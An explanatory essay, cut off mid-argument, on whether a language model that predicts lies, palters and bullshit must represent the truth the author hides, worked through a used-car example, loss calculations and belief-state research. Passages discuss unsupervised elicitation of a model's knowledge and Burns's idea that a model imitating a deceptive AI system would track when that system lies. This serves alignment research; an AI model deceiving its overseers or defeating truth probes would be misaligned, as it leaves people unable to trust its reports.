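# Does predicting deceptive and persuasive text require representing the truth the author hides?

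## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. Liars, propagandists, marketers and fraudsters wrote some of that text. Researchers disagree about what a model must learn to predict these authors well. It may need some representation of what is true, or representing what the authors believed and wanted may be enough.

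Suppose someone selling a used car knows that the gearbox is failing. It slips out of third gear when warm, and a garage has quoted more for the repair than the car is worth. The advertisement reads "One owner, new tyres, full service history. Gearbox smooth." The claim about the gearbox is a lie, but the rest is true. A program that had read only as far as "Gearbox" would have to guess what comes next.

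### How training scores a guess

This guessing is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and these probabilities sum to 1. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the log loss, from the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, measured in bits, so the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 5 bits for 1/32. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection of text. A model with only this training is a base model. Chat assistants begin as base models and are then trained further to answer as an assistant would.

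Suppose that of every 100 advertisements with the same opening, 80 continue with "smooth" and 20 with "worn". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.32 bits on each "smooth" and 2.32 bits on each "worn", an average of 0.72 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has almost no loss on "smooth" but 6.64 bits on "worn", an average of 1.34 bits. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often authors write each word.

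That sum doesn't include the state of any gearbox. If 30 of the 80 sellers who wrote "smooth" were lying, every figure would be the same, because a correct prediction gets the same score whether the statement is a lie or the truth. A base model can learn about gearboxes only because they affect the words people write.

### Five sellers of the same car

Three things behind any advertisement are easy to confuse. The facts, W, are how things are in the world the text describes, whatever anyone thinks. The author's belief, B, is what the author takes the facts to be, and it may be mistaken. The author's intent, I, is what the author wants the reader to think, whether or not the author believes it. When a well-informed seller describes a car honestly, all three agree. In the other four cases below, the gearbox is failing and the three do not all agree.

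| Seller | Facts (W) | Belief (B) | Intent (I): the reader should think it is | Words in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | failing | failing | failing | "Gearbox needs replacing, priced to match" |
| Mistaken | failing | sound | sound | "Gearbox smooth" |
| Lying | failing | failing | sound | "Gearbox smooth" |
| Misleading with true statements | failing | failing | sound | "Drove it to the coast and back last weekend" |
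| Indifferent to the truth | failing | no view | sound, if that sells the car | "Runs like new" |

A lie is a statement the author believes to be false, made so that the reader will believe it, so the mistaken seller is not lying even though both seller and liar publish the same two words. This definition is close to the traditional one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which does not require the statement to be false. The entry uses an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner interrogated about a comrade's whereabouts names the cemetery to mislead his guards, believing the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner's statement is true, but he lied by the traditional definition. A car seller could likewise lie with a true statement by hiding a fault that a careless mechanic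 had only imagined. Some dictionaries require a lie to be false, but then whether someone lied would depend on W, and what sets the liar apart is a gap between B and I.

Research on detecting deceptive text has often blurred the distinction between deception and falsehood. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, argue that a statement is deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is true. In their example, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to seem informed is deceiving with a correct sentence. They add that a text can be deceptive as a whole while much of it is accurate, like the advertisement, which describes the tyres accurately. They call factual correctness and deceptive intent "mutually independent". This is right as a point about definitions, since either can occur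 without the other, but the two can still be related in practice. People who believe that their own gearbox is failing are usually correct, so a seller's lie about it is usually false as well.

The seller who mentions the trip to the coast is paltering, which means misleading a reader with true statements chosen for the false impression they leave. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) asked participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer wrote to ask whether the car had ever had problems. One group could lie and say it had never had any. Another group could avoid the question with two true statements, that the car drove very smoothly and that it had started without trouble the week before, at five degrees below zero Fahrenheit.

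Writers on deception disagree about what counts as lying. Rogers and colleagues speak of "lying by omission" when a seller just fails to mention the faulty transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that lying, on the traditional definition, requires a statement. It also excludes palters from lying, though it notes that some philosophers would count any deliberately deceptive statement as a lie. The narrow usage is more useful for thinking about prediction, because the palterer and the liar have identical entries for W, B and I in the table yet write different words. Knowing what a seller believes and wants the buyer to think is not enough to tell how the seller will mislead the buyer, since some people who are willing to mislead will not write a false sentence.

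The last seller might be a dealer who writes "Runs like new" on every listing, whatever the car's condition, without looking under the bonnet. Philosophers call this bullshit, a technical term from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* for talk by someone indifferent to whether it is true. Frankfurt says a liar has to think he knows the truth, and so pays attention to the facts, while a bullshitter needs no such conviction and picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, notes that Frankfurt nonetheless classes both as forms of deception. The dealer wants to seem to know his stock, and he cares what the buyer believes about the gearbox only because it helps close the sale.

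A model can infer what sort of seller wrote an advertisement from its text and context, even though the sellers are not labeled. The cues might include the site, the spelling, a fussy list of service dates, or a phone number that appears under forty other listings. A persona is a cluster of authors who share features, such as reliability, that a model can infer from context. "Trade dealer with stock phrases" could be one persona, and "enthusiast who over-explains" another.

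### The claim and the objection

The claim is that a model good enough at predicting misleading authors will represent both the facts they are hiding and their intent to misstate them. The argument is that these authors choose their words based on those facts, so information about the facts makes the words easier to predict.

The objection is that what a seller writes depends on what he believes and wants, and a fault he never noticed cannot shape his advertisement. On this view, a model of the author's beliefs and intent is enough to predict the text, without a model of the world itself.

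One side has in mind a fact-tracking predictor, which represents the facts separately from any author's beliefs. The other has in mind a belief-only predictor, which represents what authors believe and intend, and nothing about the facts beyond that. "Represents" means that the model's internal state carries the information in a form the model can use to make predictions. It does not imply that the model is aware of anything.

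The two predictors differ less than their names suggest. A belief-only predictor can represent that owners who hear grinding in third gear expect a large bill, and that most mechanics would agree with them. Where people are right about gearboxes, an accurate representation of their beliefs is also accurate about gearboxes. A belief-only predictor can even represent a disagreement, such as a mechanic thinking the gearbox is failing while the seller thinks it is sound, since both are beliefs. Of the two, only the fact-tracking predictor could represent a fault that nobody has noticed.

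The step that carries the objection has a name in probability theory. One variable screens off another when, once known, it makes the other useless for prediction. If T stands for the words of the advertisement, the objection says that belief and intent screen off the facts:

P(T | B, I, W) = P(T | B, I)

The left side is the probability of the words given the seller's belief, the seller's intent and the true state of the gearbox. The right side omits the state of the gearbox. If the two are equal, someone who already knows what the seller believes and wants learns nothing more about the advertisement's wording by inspecting the gearbox. The equation takes B and I as known, but a model has to infer both from text.

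### Three things a model could represent

When researchers find something inside a model that correlates with whether statements are true, it could represent the facts, this particular author's beliefs, or an average of informed human opinion. The average is roughly what well-informed people would say about the question before any adjustment for one writer's slant or motives. According to a comment thread from December 2023, this average is the most that a base model could contain.

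The car example can separate the facts, the author's belief and informed opinion. Suppose every mechanic and owners' forum holds that this make of gearbox outlasts the engine, but a bad batch of castings has made them wrong about one year's production, and the gearbox in this car is failing. A seller who has felt it slip believes it is failing, so his belief matches the facts but not informed opinion. A seller who drives only short trips and has never warmed the gearbox up could wrongly believe it is sound, in agreement with informed opinion. For most statements, all three agree. Nearly everyone who writes about the capital of France has it right, for example, so a researcher cannot use such questions to find out which of the three a model represents.

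That matters for a line of safety research that tries to find out what a model takes to be true by looking inside it, without people marking answers right or wrong. Researchers hope to use such methods on questions too hard for people to check. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, describe one version, unsupervised elicitation, as steering a model towards truthful outputs "with no external labels at all". Without labels, a method has to identify truth by some general property, such as consistency, and a model's representation of human belief may have the same property. The method could then find that representation instead and pass every check people can run. On the hard questions, it would return the answers people would have given, errors included. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expect that future unsupervised methods will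 still have a related difficulty in telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

The modern discussion of this question began with a post that Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, published in December 2022 to accompany a paper on one of these methods. He guessed that language models at the time might represent only something like "what a human would say" is true, and that far more capable models would also represent what is actually true, reasoning that truth is useful for predicting text. He presented this as a rough sketch. In the comments, he estimated a 75 to 80 per cent chance that a much more capable model would represent truth in this way or that developers could easily adapt one to do so, with most of that probability on the second possibility.

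## Why a liar's text depends on the facts the liar hides

Burns's reasoning that truth is useful for predicting text is easiest to accept for honest authors. If a seller admits that a car's gearbox is failing, a model with a good estimate of the gearbox's condition can predict the advertisement better. A seller who hides the fault tries to keep the facts from shaping his text, but they usually still affect it, because what he leaves out or words carefully depends on where the fault is.

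A hidden fact sometimes affects which topics a text leaves out. A car advertisement that covers the tyres, service history, upholstery and stereo but not the gearbox is more likely to come from someone with a bad gearbox. A denial can also be more specific than an honest author would need. "No gearbox trouble since the spring" is an odd description of a gearbox that has never given trouble, and a company that announces that hackers took no card numbers may have lost its customers' addresses. The false story also has to fit whatever the reader can check. If the buyer will see a garage invoice for a gearbox inspection, the seller can't claim that no mechanic has ever looked at the gearbox, but he can call the inspection routine.

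Frankfurt makes the same point in *On Bullshit*. A liar puts a particular falsehood at a particular place among the reader's beliefs, and the truths around that place limit what he can write. To lie effectively, Frankfurt says, he has to design the falsehood "under the guidance of that truth", meaning what the liar believes is true, whether or not it is.

So a language model that estimates the hidden fact from other text, and uses the estimate, should predict a liar's text better than one that doesn't. The size of the improvement can be calculated.

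### What the condition of the gearbox is worth

In this example, 20 per cent of the cars in a market have a failing gearbox, and we assume for now that every seller knows the condition of his own car. At the point in the advertisement where the gearbox would come up, a seller praises it, doesn't mention it or admits the fault. The invented figures below give the share of sellers who do each.

| Gearbox | Share of cars | Praises it | Leaves it out | Admits the fault |
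|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Failing | 20% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| All cars | 100% | 54% | 44% | 2% |

A model with no information about a particular car does best by predicting the bottom row, and its average loss on this choice is 1.11 bits. A model that had the condition of each gearbox could use the matching row instead. Its loss would be 0.97 bits on sound cars and 1.30 bits on failing ones, an average of 1.04 bits over the whole market. Having the hidden fact would therefore reduce the loss by a little under 0.08 bits, or 7 per cent.

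The saving is small because most sellers of either kind of car do one of the same two things, and both are common in each group. It is still above zero because, although three in ten sellers with a failing gearbox publish the same praise as honest sellers, honest sellers publish it at a different rate.

### Estimating the fact from earlier words

A model can't inspect the gearbox, so it has to work from clues. Suppose 20 of every 100 advertised cars have a failing gearbox, and the phrase "quick sale" appears near the top of 50 per cent of the advertisements for those cars and 10 per cent of those for sound cars. The phrase then appears for 10 failing cars and 8 sound ones, so reading it raises the probability of a failing gearbox from 20 per cent to 10/18, about 56 per cent.

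The prediction for the gearbox sentence should change with it. Mixing the two rows of the table in proportions of 56 and 44 gives a 43 per cent chance of praise, 51 per cent of silence and 6 per cent of an admission, compared with 54, 44 and 2 before. This assumes that the phrase is related to the gearbox sentence only through the condition of the gearbox. Averaged over all advertisements, with or without the phrase, the clue saves about 0.013 bits, a sixth of the 0.08 bits that knowing the gearbox's condition would save. No clue that works only through the gearbox can save more than 0.08 bits on this sentence.

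A model could predict one sentence from one clue without representing the gearbox fault, by associating "quick sale" directly with the figures 43, 51 and 6. But real advertisements have many clues, and a bad gearbox affects many sentences, including the price, the reason for selling and whether the seller offers a test drive. If ten clues each bear on ten later statements, the model would need 100 direct associations. If it first estimated the fault, it would need only 20 links, ten from the clues to the estimate and ten from the estimate to the statements. The direct associations would also give wrong predictions when several clues appear together, unless the model combined them in the way that a shared cause requires.

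Combining the clues correctly is easy once there is an estimate to update. Suppose the odds that the gearbox is failing start at 1 to 4. "Quick sale" is five times as common among failing cars, so the odds become 5 to 4. If the seller then says nothing about the gearbox, and that silence is 1.5 times as common among failing cars, the odds become 7.5 to 4, or a probability of 65 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, each clue adds a number to a running total. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) applies this idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In its analysis, an ideal learner has to keep only the running log-odds of the hidden cause. According to its title, small trained networks track such evidence.

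Because a model can use one estimate for many predictions, there is reason to expect it to form an internal estimate of something that behaves like the fault. This doesn't prove that a model has to form one. It also doesn't settle whether the estimate is of the fault or of the seller's opinion of it, since the two always agree under the table's assumptions.

### Truth as a property of the speaker

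Burns's version of the argument is more about the author than the subject. A film review that starts out negative will probably stay negative, so a model that represents the review's sentiment predicts the rest of it better. Burns suggested that, similarly, a text that has been true so far will probably stay true, so it helps a model to infer whether the statements it has already read are true.

For example, half of the authors who write pages of two-choice questions and answers might get 95 per cent of the answers right, while the other half guess. After three right answers, the probability that the author is reliable rises from 50 to 87 per cent, and a model should put 89 per cent on the right answer to the fourth question. To do this, the model has to recognise that the earlier answers were right and identify the right answer to the new question. A model that could do neither would stay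 at 50 per cent however many answers it had read.

The same reasoning applies to a consistent liar. If the first three answers are all wrong, and the questions are too easy for these to be honest mistakes, the model should predict a fourth wrong answer. It needs the right answer to tell which answers are wrong. Burns similarly guessed that a model imitating a deceptive AI system would have to represent internally when that system was lying, because the lying would have to be deliberate.

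Burns then extended the argument beyond what people know. He imagined a prompt made of questions that the model could answer and no human could, each with its correct answer. He expected a good predictor to go on giving correct answers, and concluded that it would represent the truth of a statement as something it can infer about the speaker. This step is weaker, because nobody writing on the web today can reliably answer such questions, so tracking that kind of truth does little to help a model predict ordinary training text. Burns recognised this problem and suggested prompting or adjusting a model so that it gives some weight to the possibility of a truthful superhuman author. He also worried that a model might have the relevant knowledge and still not work out whether a given sentence is true, if doing so helped too little with prediction. One commenter agreed that such a model might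 represent the truth in some sense, but doubted that Burns had shown it would be simpler to extract than whatever answer minimises the loss.

### How much the truth reveals about a lie

The two-answer questions favored the argument because a liar had only one wrong answer to give. With more answers, how much knowing the truth helps predict the lie depends on how the liar picks among the wrong ones.

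Take a question with *n* equally likely answers. A model that doesn't have the truth spreads its probability evenly and loses log₂ *n* bits. If the author is honest, having the truth removes the whole loss. If the author lies by picking any wrong answer at random, the truth rules out one option and leaves *n* − 1, so it saves only

log₂ *n* − log₂ (*n* − 1) bits.

A liar can also compute the lie from the truth. A company that always inflates its sales by 20 per cent will report 600 units when it sold 500, and 540 when it sold 450. A model that has the true figure and the rule can predict the false figure exactly.

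| Possible answers | Loss without the truth | Saved if the author is honest | Saved if he picks a wrong answer at random | Saved if he computes the lie from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| 512 | 9 bits | 9 bits | 0.003 bits | 9 bits |

So for the same question, knowing the truth can be almost useless or essential for predicting a lie, depending on the liar. Most real lies probably fall in between. If a company reports one of the eight figures just above its real one, knowing the real figure reduces the uncertainty about the reported one from about 9 bits to 3.

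Plausible lies complicate this in another way, because liars who want to be believed choose their lies with the reader's beliefs in mind. Someone who wants to mislead a reader about the capital of Australia will write "Sydney", not "Lisbon". The model can predict this lie quite well, but mainly because it has a good idea of what a misinformed reader would accept. Knowing that the capital is really Canberra adds little. A model that tracks the reader's beliefs may therefore get most of the available improvement in prediction.

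A model can also predict the computed lie without representing the truth. If it reads only the company's press releases, it can learn that the company reports 600 units without ever representing the true figure of 500. The true figure becomes useful when other documents depend on it too. Suppose the company inflates its sales by 20 per cent for investors and understates them by 20 per cent for the tax office, while an auditor's report gives the real number. The three documents contain 600, 400 and 500, and a model can predict all of them from the true figure and two simple rules. As with the gearbox, one estimate can replace many separate associations, and it replaces more of them as more statements depend on the same hidden fact.

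### Propagandists, marketers and tricksters

Propagandists have to follow the facts more closely when readers can check them, so propaganda usually mixes text that depends closely on the facts with text that hardly depends on them. For example, after an army loses a town, its defence ministry might announce that the troops have "taken up stronger positions west of the river". The ministry leaves out the retreat and the casualties, but it gives the right location because residents and reporters can see where the soldiers are. A model with a good estimate of the real front line could predict "west of the river" and might also predict which town the ministry will stop mentioning. If the ministry also calls the enemy cowardly, as it does every week, knowing the state of the front would not help the model predict those words.

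Marketers who palter follow the facts very closely. A yoghurt maker whose product is low in fat and high in sugar advertises it as low in fat, and a competitor with the opposite recipe advertises low sugar. Both labels are true, and each maker chose its label by considering which facts would help and which would hurt. A model with the recipes could predict both labels, including what each leaves out. Other advertising copy depends much less on the product. Frankfurt says advertising, public relations and politics are full of classic examples of bullshit, and that skilled people in these trades rely on market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word right. Text produced this way depends on the audience's reactions, so a model would have to represent the audience to predict it.

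Tricksters lie for the pleasure of deceiving, and Frankfurt discusses Augustine's view that only such people are real liars. For them, a statement's falsity is a reason to make it, so the truth strongly influences what they write. Knowing the truth may still do little to help a model predict their text, because a statement that only has to be false could be almost anything. A hoaxer who also wants the hoax to work has fewer options, and these again depend on what his readers would believe.

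Frankfurt thinks that people like this are rare, and that for most people the fact that a statement is false is a reason, perhaps a weak one, not to make it. This explains why a liar's text is mostly true. The seller who lies about his gearbox has no reason to lie about his tyres. A model that represents facts about cars can predict his sentences about tyres as it would an honest seller's, and has to treat him differently only in the few sentences where he has something to hide.

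### Bullshit, where the argument mostly fails

The argument holds only if the author responds to the facts, either by reporting them or by avoiding them. Frankfurt's bullshitter does neither. Frankfurt compares honest people and liars to players on opposite sides of the same game, and says the bullshitter ignores the game's demands. The bullshitter is also willing to make up the surrounding context instead of just inserting one falsehood in one place, so he is free of the constraint that makes a lie informative about what it hides.

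A dealer who writes "Runs like new" on every listing uses the same words for sound and failing cars, so knowing the condition of the gearbox saves 0 bits in predicting his text. If dealers like him write half the advertisements in the market, and a model can recognise them, the average saving falls from about 0.08 bits to 0.04. To predict these dealers' advertisements, the model needs their stock phrases and some idea of what attracts buyers.

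Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt says its fault is that it is phoney, and a phoney statement can happen to be accurate. Some of the dealer's cars do run like new. To identify him, a model has to detect that his words don't vary with anything, because it can't rely on their being false, as it could with someone who always gets easy questions wrong.

Frankfurt allows one exception. The bullshitter does pay attention to facts that affect whether he will get away with it. The dealer won't write "Runs like new" under a photograph of a car on a tow truck. So some facts still affect the text, but only those the reader could notice, and these are the facts a model could most easily pick up from the rest of the page. How much this weakens the argument depends on how much of the training text is bullshit. Frankfurt says people can't avoid producing it when they have to talk about things they know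 little about, which describes a good deal of public writing. He doesn't claim to know whether there is more of it than there used to be.

### What an optimal predictor has to track

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality that led to it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe this kind of intuition as natural but not formal. They replace it with ideas from computational mechanics, a theory developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

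The theory treats text as the output of a source with hidden states. In the simplest version, a hidden Markov model, the source is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A predictor receives only the tokens, so to predict as well as possible, it has to track the probability of each state given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities the belief state. It represents the predictor's uncertainty about the source, not the author's belief, B.

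When a new token *x* arrives, the belief state η changes to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities add to 1. The car market is a source with two states, sound and failing, and the state never changes within an advertisement. The belief state starts at (0.8, 0.2). If we treat "quick sale" as a single token, reading it multiplies these probabilities by 0.1 and 0.5, which gives (0.08, 0.10). Dividing by their sum, 0.18, gives a new belief state of (0.44, 0.56), whose second entry is the 56 per cent from earlier.

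A predictor has to track more than it needs for the next token. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then a random binary digit. An observer who starts partway through and sees "01" knows that the random digit is next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next digit, but the first can be certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give 1 a 75 per cent chance. An observer who remembered only the equal chances would lack information needed one step later. Likewise, "quick sale" may not affect the next word of an advertisement but still change the odds of a sentence ten lines later.

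Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network has what the theory says a perfect predictor needs. They generated sequences from a source with three hidden states and three tokens, and trained a small transformer to predict the next token. The possible belief states about this source form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The researchers fitted a linear regression to recover the belief state from the 64 numbers that make up the network's final-layer activation, and the recovered points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

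In another experiment, the source emitted two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next token would lose the differences between those states. Shai and colleagues found that the network kept these differences, although they had to combine activations from all the layers to see them. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

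These sources had only three to five hidden states, so they were far simpler than a used-car market. Shai and colleagues point out that for natural language the full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so a model could hold only a compressed version. They did not test whether the network updates its belief state by anything like the formula above. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the belief states in this linear form. A network can therefore predict optimally without storing belief states in a form that a simple regression can find, although ordinary training did produce that form here.

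Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same thing in six openly available language models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. They designed most of these hidden Markov models for the study, so they were unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different belief state, the language models' predictions moved towards those the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

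That is better evidence than a probe alone, because it connects the representation to what the model predicts. It has gaps, some of which Balcells and colleagues acknowledge. They chose sources on which the models predicted well. The models were typically as accurate as a simple rule that looks only at the last three to five letters, though their activations seemed to contain more information than the output used. The experiments also left open whether information in a belief state that isn't needed for the next token affects later predictions. That gap is important for the argument about liars, since a hidden fact often matters only later in the text.

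Still, the theory suits authors with something to hide. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate parts of one large source, so that a model has to work out from context both which user it is reading and what state that user is in. For the advertisements, the model has to infer both what the seller is selling and whether he is an honest owner, a liar or the dealer with stock phrases. The two inferences depend on each other, because silence about the gearbox is more informative from an owner who describes everything else in detail than from a dealer who never describes anything.

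### Facts that make no difference to the text

The result doesn't guarantee that the hidden states are things in the world. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that any probability distribution over sequences of tokens can come from a source with hidden states, if the definition of such a source is somewhat generalised. That would include text about nothing at all. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same text, and they expect a transformer to represent the smallest one. Calling one of that model's states "failing gearbox" is a human interpretation that may not fit.

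What the smallest version leaves out is known exactly. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all the histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Two histories *h* and *h′* belong to the same group, or causal state, if

P(future | *h*) = P(future | *h′*)

for every possible future. They prove that these groups are the smallest set of distinctions that still allows the most accurate prediction possible. Every distinction that affects later text survives, and every distinction that doesn't affect it disappears.

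A worn bearing and a bent selector fork are different faults, but if sellers write the same things about both, an optimal predictor can treat them as one. It can also treat a failing gearbox and a sound one as the same when the dealer uses his stock phrase for both. The theorem sets only a minimum, so a model could keep these distinctions, but doing so would not lower its loss. In practice, a model with limited capacity may also drop distinctions that improve prediction only slightly. For the liar who picks at random among 511 wrong answers, storing the truth would save only 0.003 bits.

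Some sellers may not know the condition of their gearboxes. An optimal predictor can treat a crack that no one ever notices the same as no crack. It needs to represent the gearbox's condition separately from the seller's belief about it only if the two sometimes lead to different text.

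## Whether modelling the author's beliefs is enough

So far, every seller in the car market has known the condition of his own gearbox, so a predictor that tracks the facts would have saved the same 0.08 bits as one that tracks only the seller's beliefs.

Real sellers make mistakes. Suppose each seller is right about his gearbox 90 per cent of the time, whatever its condition, and 20 per cent of gearboxes are failing, as before. In a market of 1,000 cars, the sellers divide like this:

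| Gearbox | Seller thinks it is failing | Seller thinks it is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All cars | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Twenty sellers wrongly think a failing gearbox is sound, and 80 worry about a fault that doesn't exist.

What a seller writes now depends on his opinion. The earlier figures for praise, silence and admission still apply, but they go with the belief instead of the gearbox, so a seller who thinks his gearbox is sound praises it 60 per cent of the time even if it is about to break. The average loss on the gearbox sentence depends on what information the model has:

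| Information the model has | Average loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.144 bits | none |
| The gearbox's condition | 1.103 bits | 0.04 bits |
| The seller's belief | 1.055 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Both | 1.055 bits | 0.09 bits |

Knowing the condition of the gearbox helps a model predict what the seller will write only because it is evidence of what the seller believes, so it adds nothing if the model already knows that belief.

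### What the belief screens off

The same result holds for any text that the facts can affect only through the author's mind. Let C stand for everything the model has read so far, and suppose C helps to predict the next words, T, only by revealing what the author believes and wants. Then

P(T | C) = Σ P(T | b, i) × P(b, i | C),

where the sum runs over every combination of belief *b* and intent *i*. The facts, W, don't appear. A model that gets both terms on the right-hand side correct has the lowest loss possible for a reader of C, so a belief-only predictor loses nothing on this text.

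The formula applies to liars as much as to honest authors, because a liar who is wrong about the facts bases his lie on his mistaken belief.

For the formula to hold, *b* has to cover more than one opinion. Suppose a seller thinks his gearbox is sound but has replaced the clutch twice, because he blamed it when the gears slipped. He mentions both new clutches with some pride, and a mechanic reading the advertisement suspects the gearbox. The fault has affected the text even though the seller never believed the gearbox was faulty. The objector can answer that the fault affected the text through his beliefs about clutches, and that *b* should stand for everything the author believes and remembers.

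With that definition, counterexamples to the formula are hard to find. The main ones are text that nobody's opinion shaped, such as a diagnostic printout pasted into the listing. But the belief-only predictor also has to represent much more under this wider definition, and the simplest explanation of this seller's beliefs about clutches is that he has misdiagnosed a gearbox fault.

### Guessing a belief from a recall notice

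A model can't observe the seller's belief, so it has to estimate it, and the facts can help. Suppose the model reads an article about a recall just before the advertisement, and the recall raises the chance that this car's gearbox is failing from 20 to 80 per cent. The article doesn't mention the seller. Because sellers are right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that he thinks his gearbox is failing rises from

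0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent

to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent.

The model should now assign a probability of 38 per cent to praise for the gearbox, down from 52, and 7 per cent to an admission, up from 3. The calculation used the recall to estimate the gearbox's condition, and then used that estimate to predict what the seller would say. Representing the gearbox therefore helped predict a seller who may be about to lie about it.

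The objector can answer that a model could infer the seller's worry directly from the recall, without considering the state of the gearbox. After reading enough advertisements that followed recalls, it could learn the change from 26 to 74 per cent as a regularity about sellers. This might even work better, because a recall notice can also frighten an owner whose gearbox is fine, and the calculation through the gearbox leaves that effect out.

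This is a good answer for one clue and one seller. With many clues and many sellers, a model needs fewer associations if it links the clues to the sellers' words through one intermediate estimate, as when one estimate of the fault replaced 100 direct associations. But the objector can propose an intermediate estimate too, such as what owners of this type of car tend to think of its gearbox. Recalls, high mileage and grinding noises would all change that estimate, and it would predict what sellers write. The recall is a reason to expect a shared estimate, but it could be an estimate of owners' opinions rather than the fault.

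### When the gearbox breaks anyway

A failing gearbox can break down even if its seller believes it is sound. Suppose a failing gearbox breaks down within a month 70 per cent of the time and a sound one 5 per cent of the time, and buyers always report a breakdown online. Of the 740 cars whose sellers think the gearbox is sound, 20 have failing gearboxes, of which 14 break down, and 720 have sound ones, of which 36 break down. A model that represents only the seller's belief should therefore give a report a probability of about 7 per cent (50 in 740). A model that also represents this gearbox as failing should give it 70 per cent. When the report appears, the first model's loss is 3.9 bits and the second's is 0.5.

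Across the whole market, giving the gearbox's condition to a model that already has the seller's belief saves another 0.12 bits on the buyer's report, which is more than the belief saved on the advertisement.

A model can't inspect the gearbox, but it can use evidence about the gearbox that doesn't bear on the seller. Suppose we know that a seller thinks his gearbox is sound, and we put the recall article before his advertisement. The recall doesn't change the prediction of the advertisement, because his belief is already fixed, but it does change the prediction of the buyer's report. Among 1,000 recalled cars, 260 have sellers who think the gearbox is sound, 180 of them rightly and 80 wrongly, and 65 of the 260 cars break down. The recall raises the probability that the buyer reports a breakdown from 7 to 25 per cent, while a model that tracked only the seller's belief would stay at 7.

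The objector will point out that the report is honest and was written by the buyer. A model can still predict the deceptive seller's advertisement equally well without representing the gearbox's condition. This is a serious problem for the claim that training on deception pushes a model to represent the truth. In this example, the buyers' reports push the model to do this, and they would do so even if every seller were honest.

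A writer who misleads readers, knowingly or not, may have to write again when the facts come out. A seller who deceived a buyer may have to answer the buyer's complaint. A defence ministry that sincerely but wrongly claimed to hold a town has to publish something new when photographs show enemy soldiers in the main square. A model can better predict the timing and content of these later texts if it has an estimate of the facts that will come out.

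The objector can also apply the screening-off argument to the buyer, who reports a breakdown because he believes the gearbox broke. A belief-only predictor could represent the seller's belief now and the buyer's belief next month. But it would need something to connect them, and the buyer formed his belief from how the gearbox behaved, since the seller had told him it was fine. The objector could connect them with an estimate of what someone would believe after driving the car for a month. That estimate would differ from the gearbox's condition only for faults a driver would miss or misread, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about words.

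Another weakness of the example is that training text rarely puts the two documents together. The advertisement and the complaint are on different sites, and usually nothing links them to the same car. A model that reads them separately gains little from estimating the condition of this gearbox. It gains more when many documents depend on the same fact, such as whether one year's castings were bad. It also gains when one text includes both the claim and what was later discovered, as when a judge in a fraud case quotes the advertisement and then describes what the mechanic found.

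### One world with corrections, or many worlds

To predict many authors, a model could store a separate picture of the world for each of them. Storing one shared picture and a list of where each author departs from it would take much less space. Suppose there are 50 authors and 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and each author is wrong or lying about ten. Separate pictures need 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 bits. The shared picture needs 1,000 bits, and the list needs about 5,000 more, because it has 500 departures and picking out one fact from 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The total is about 6,000 bits.

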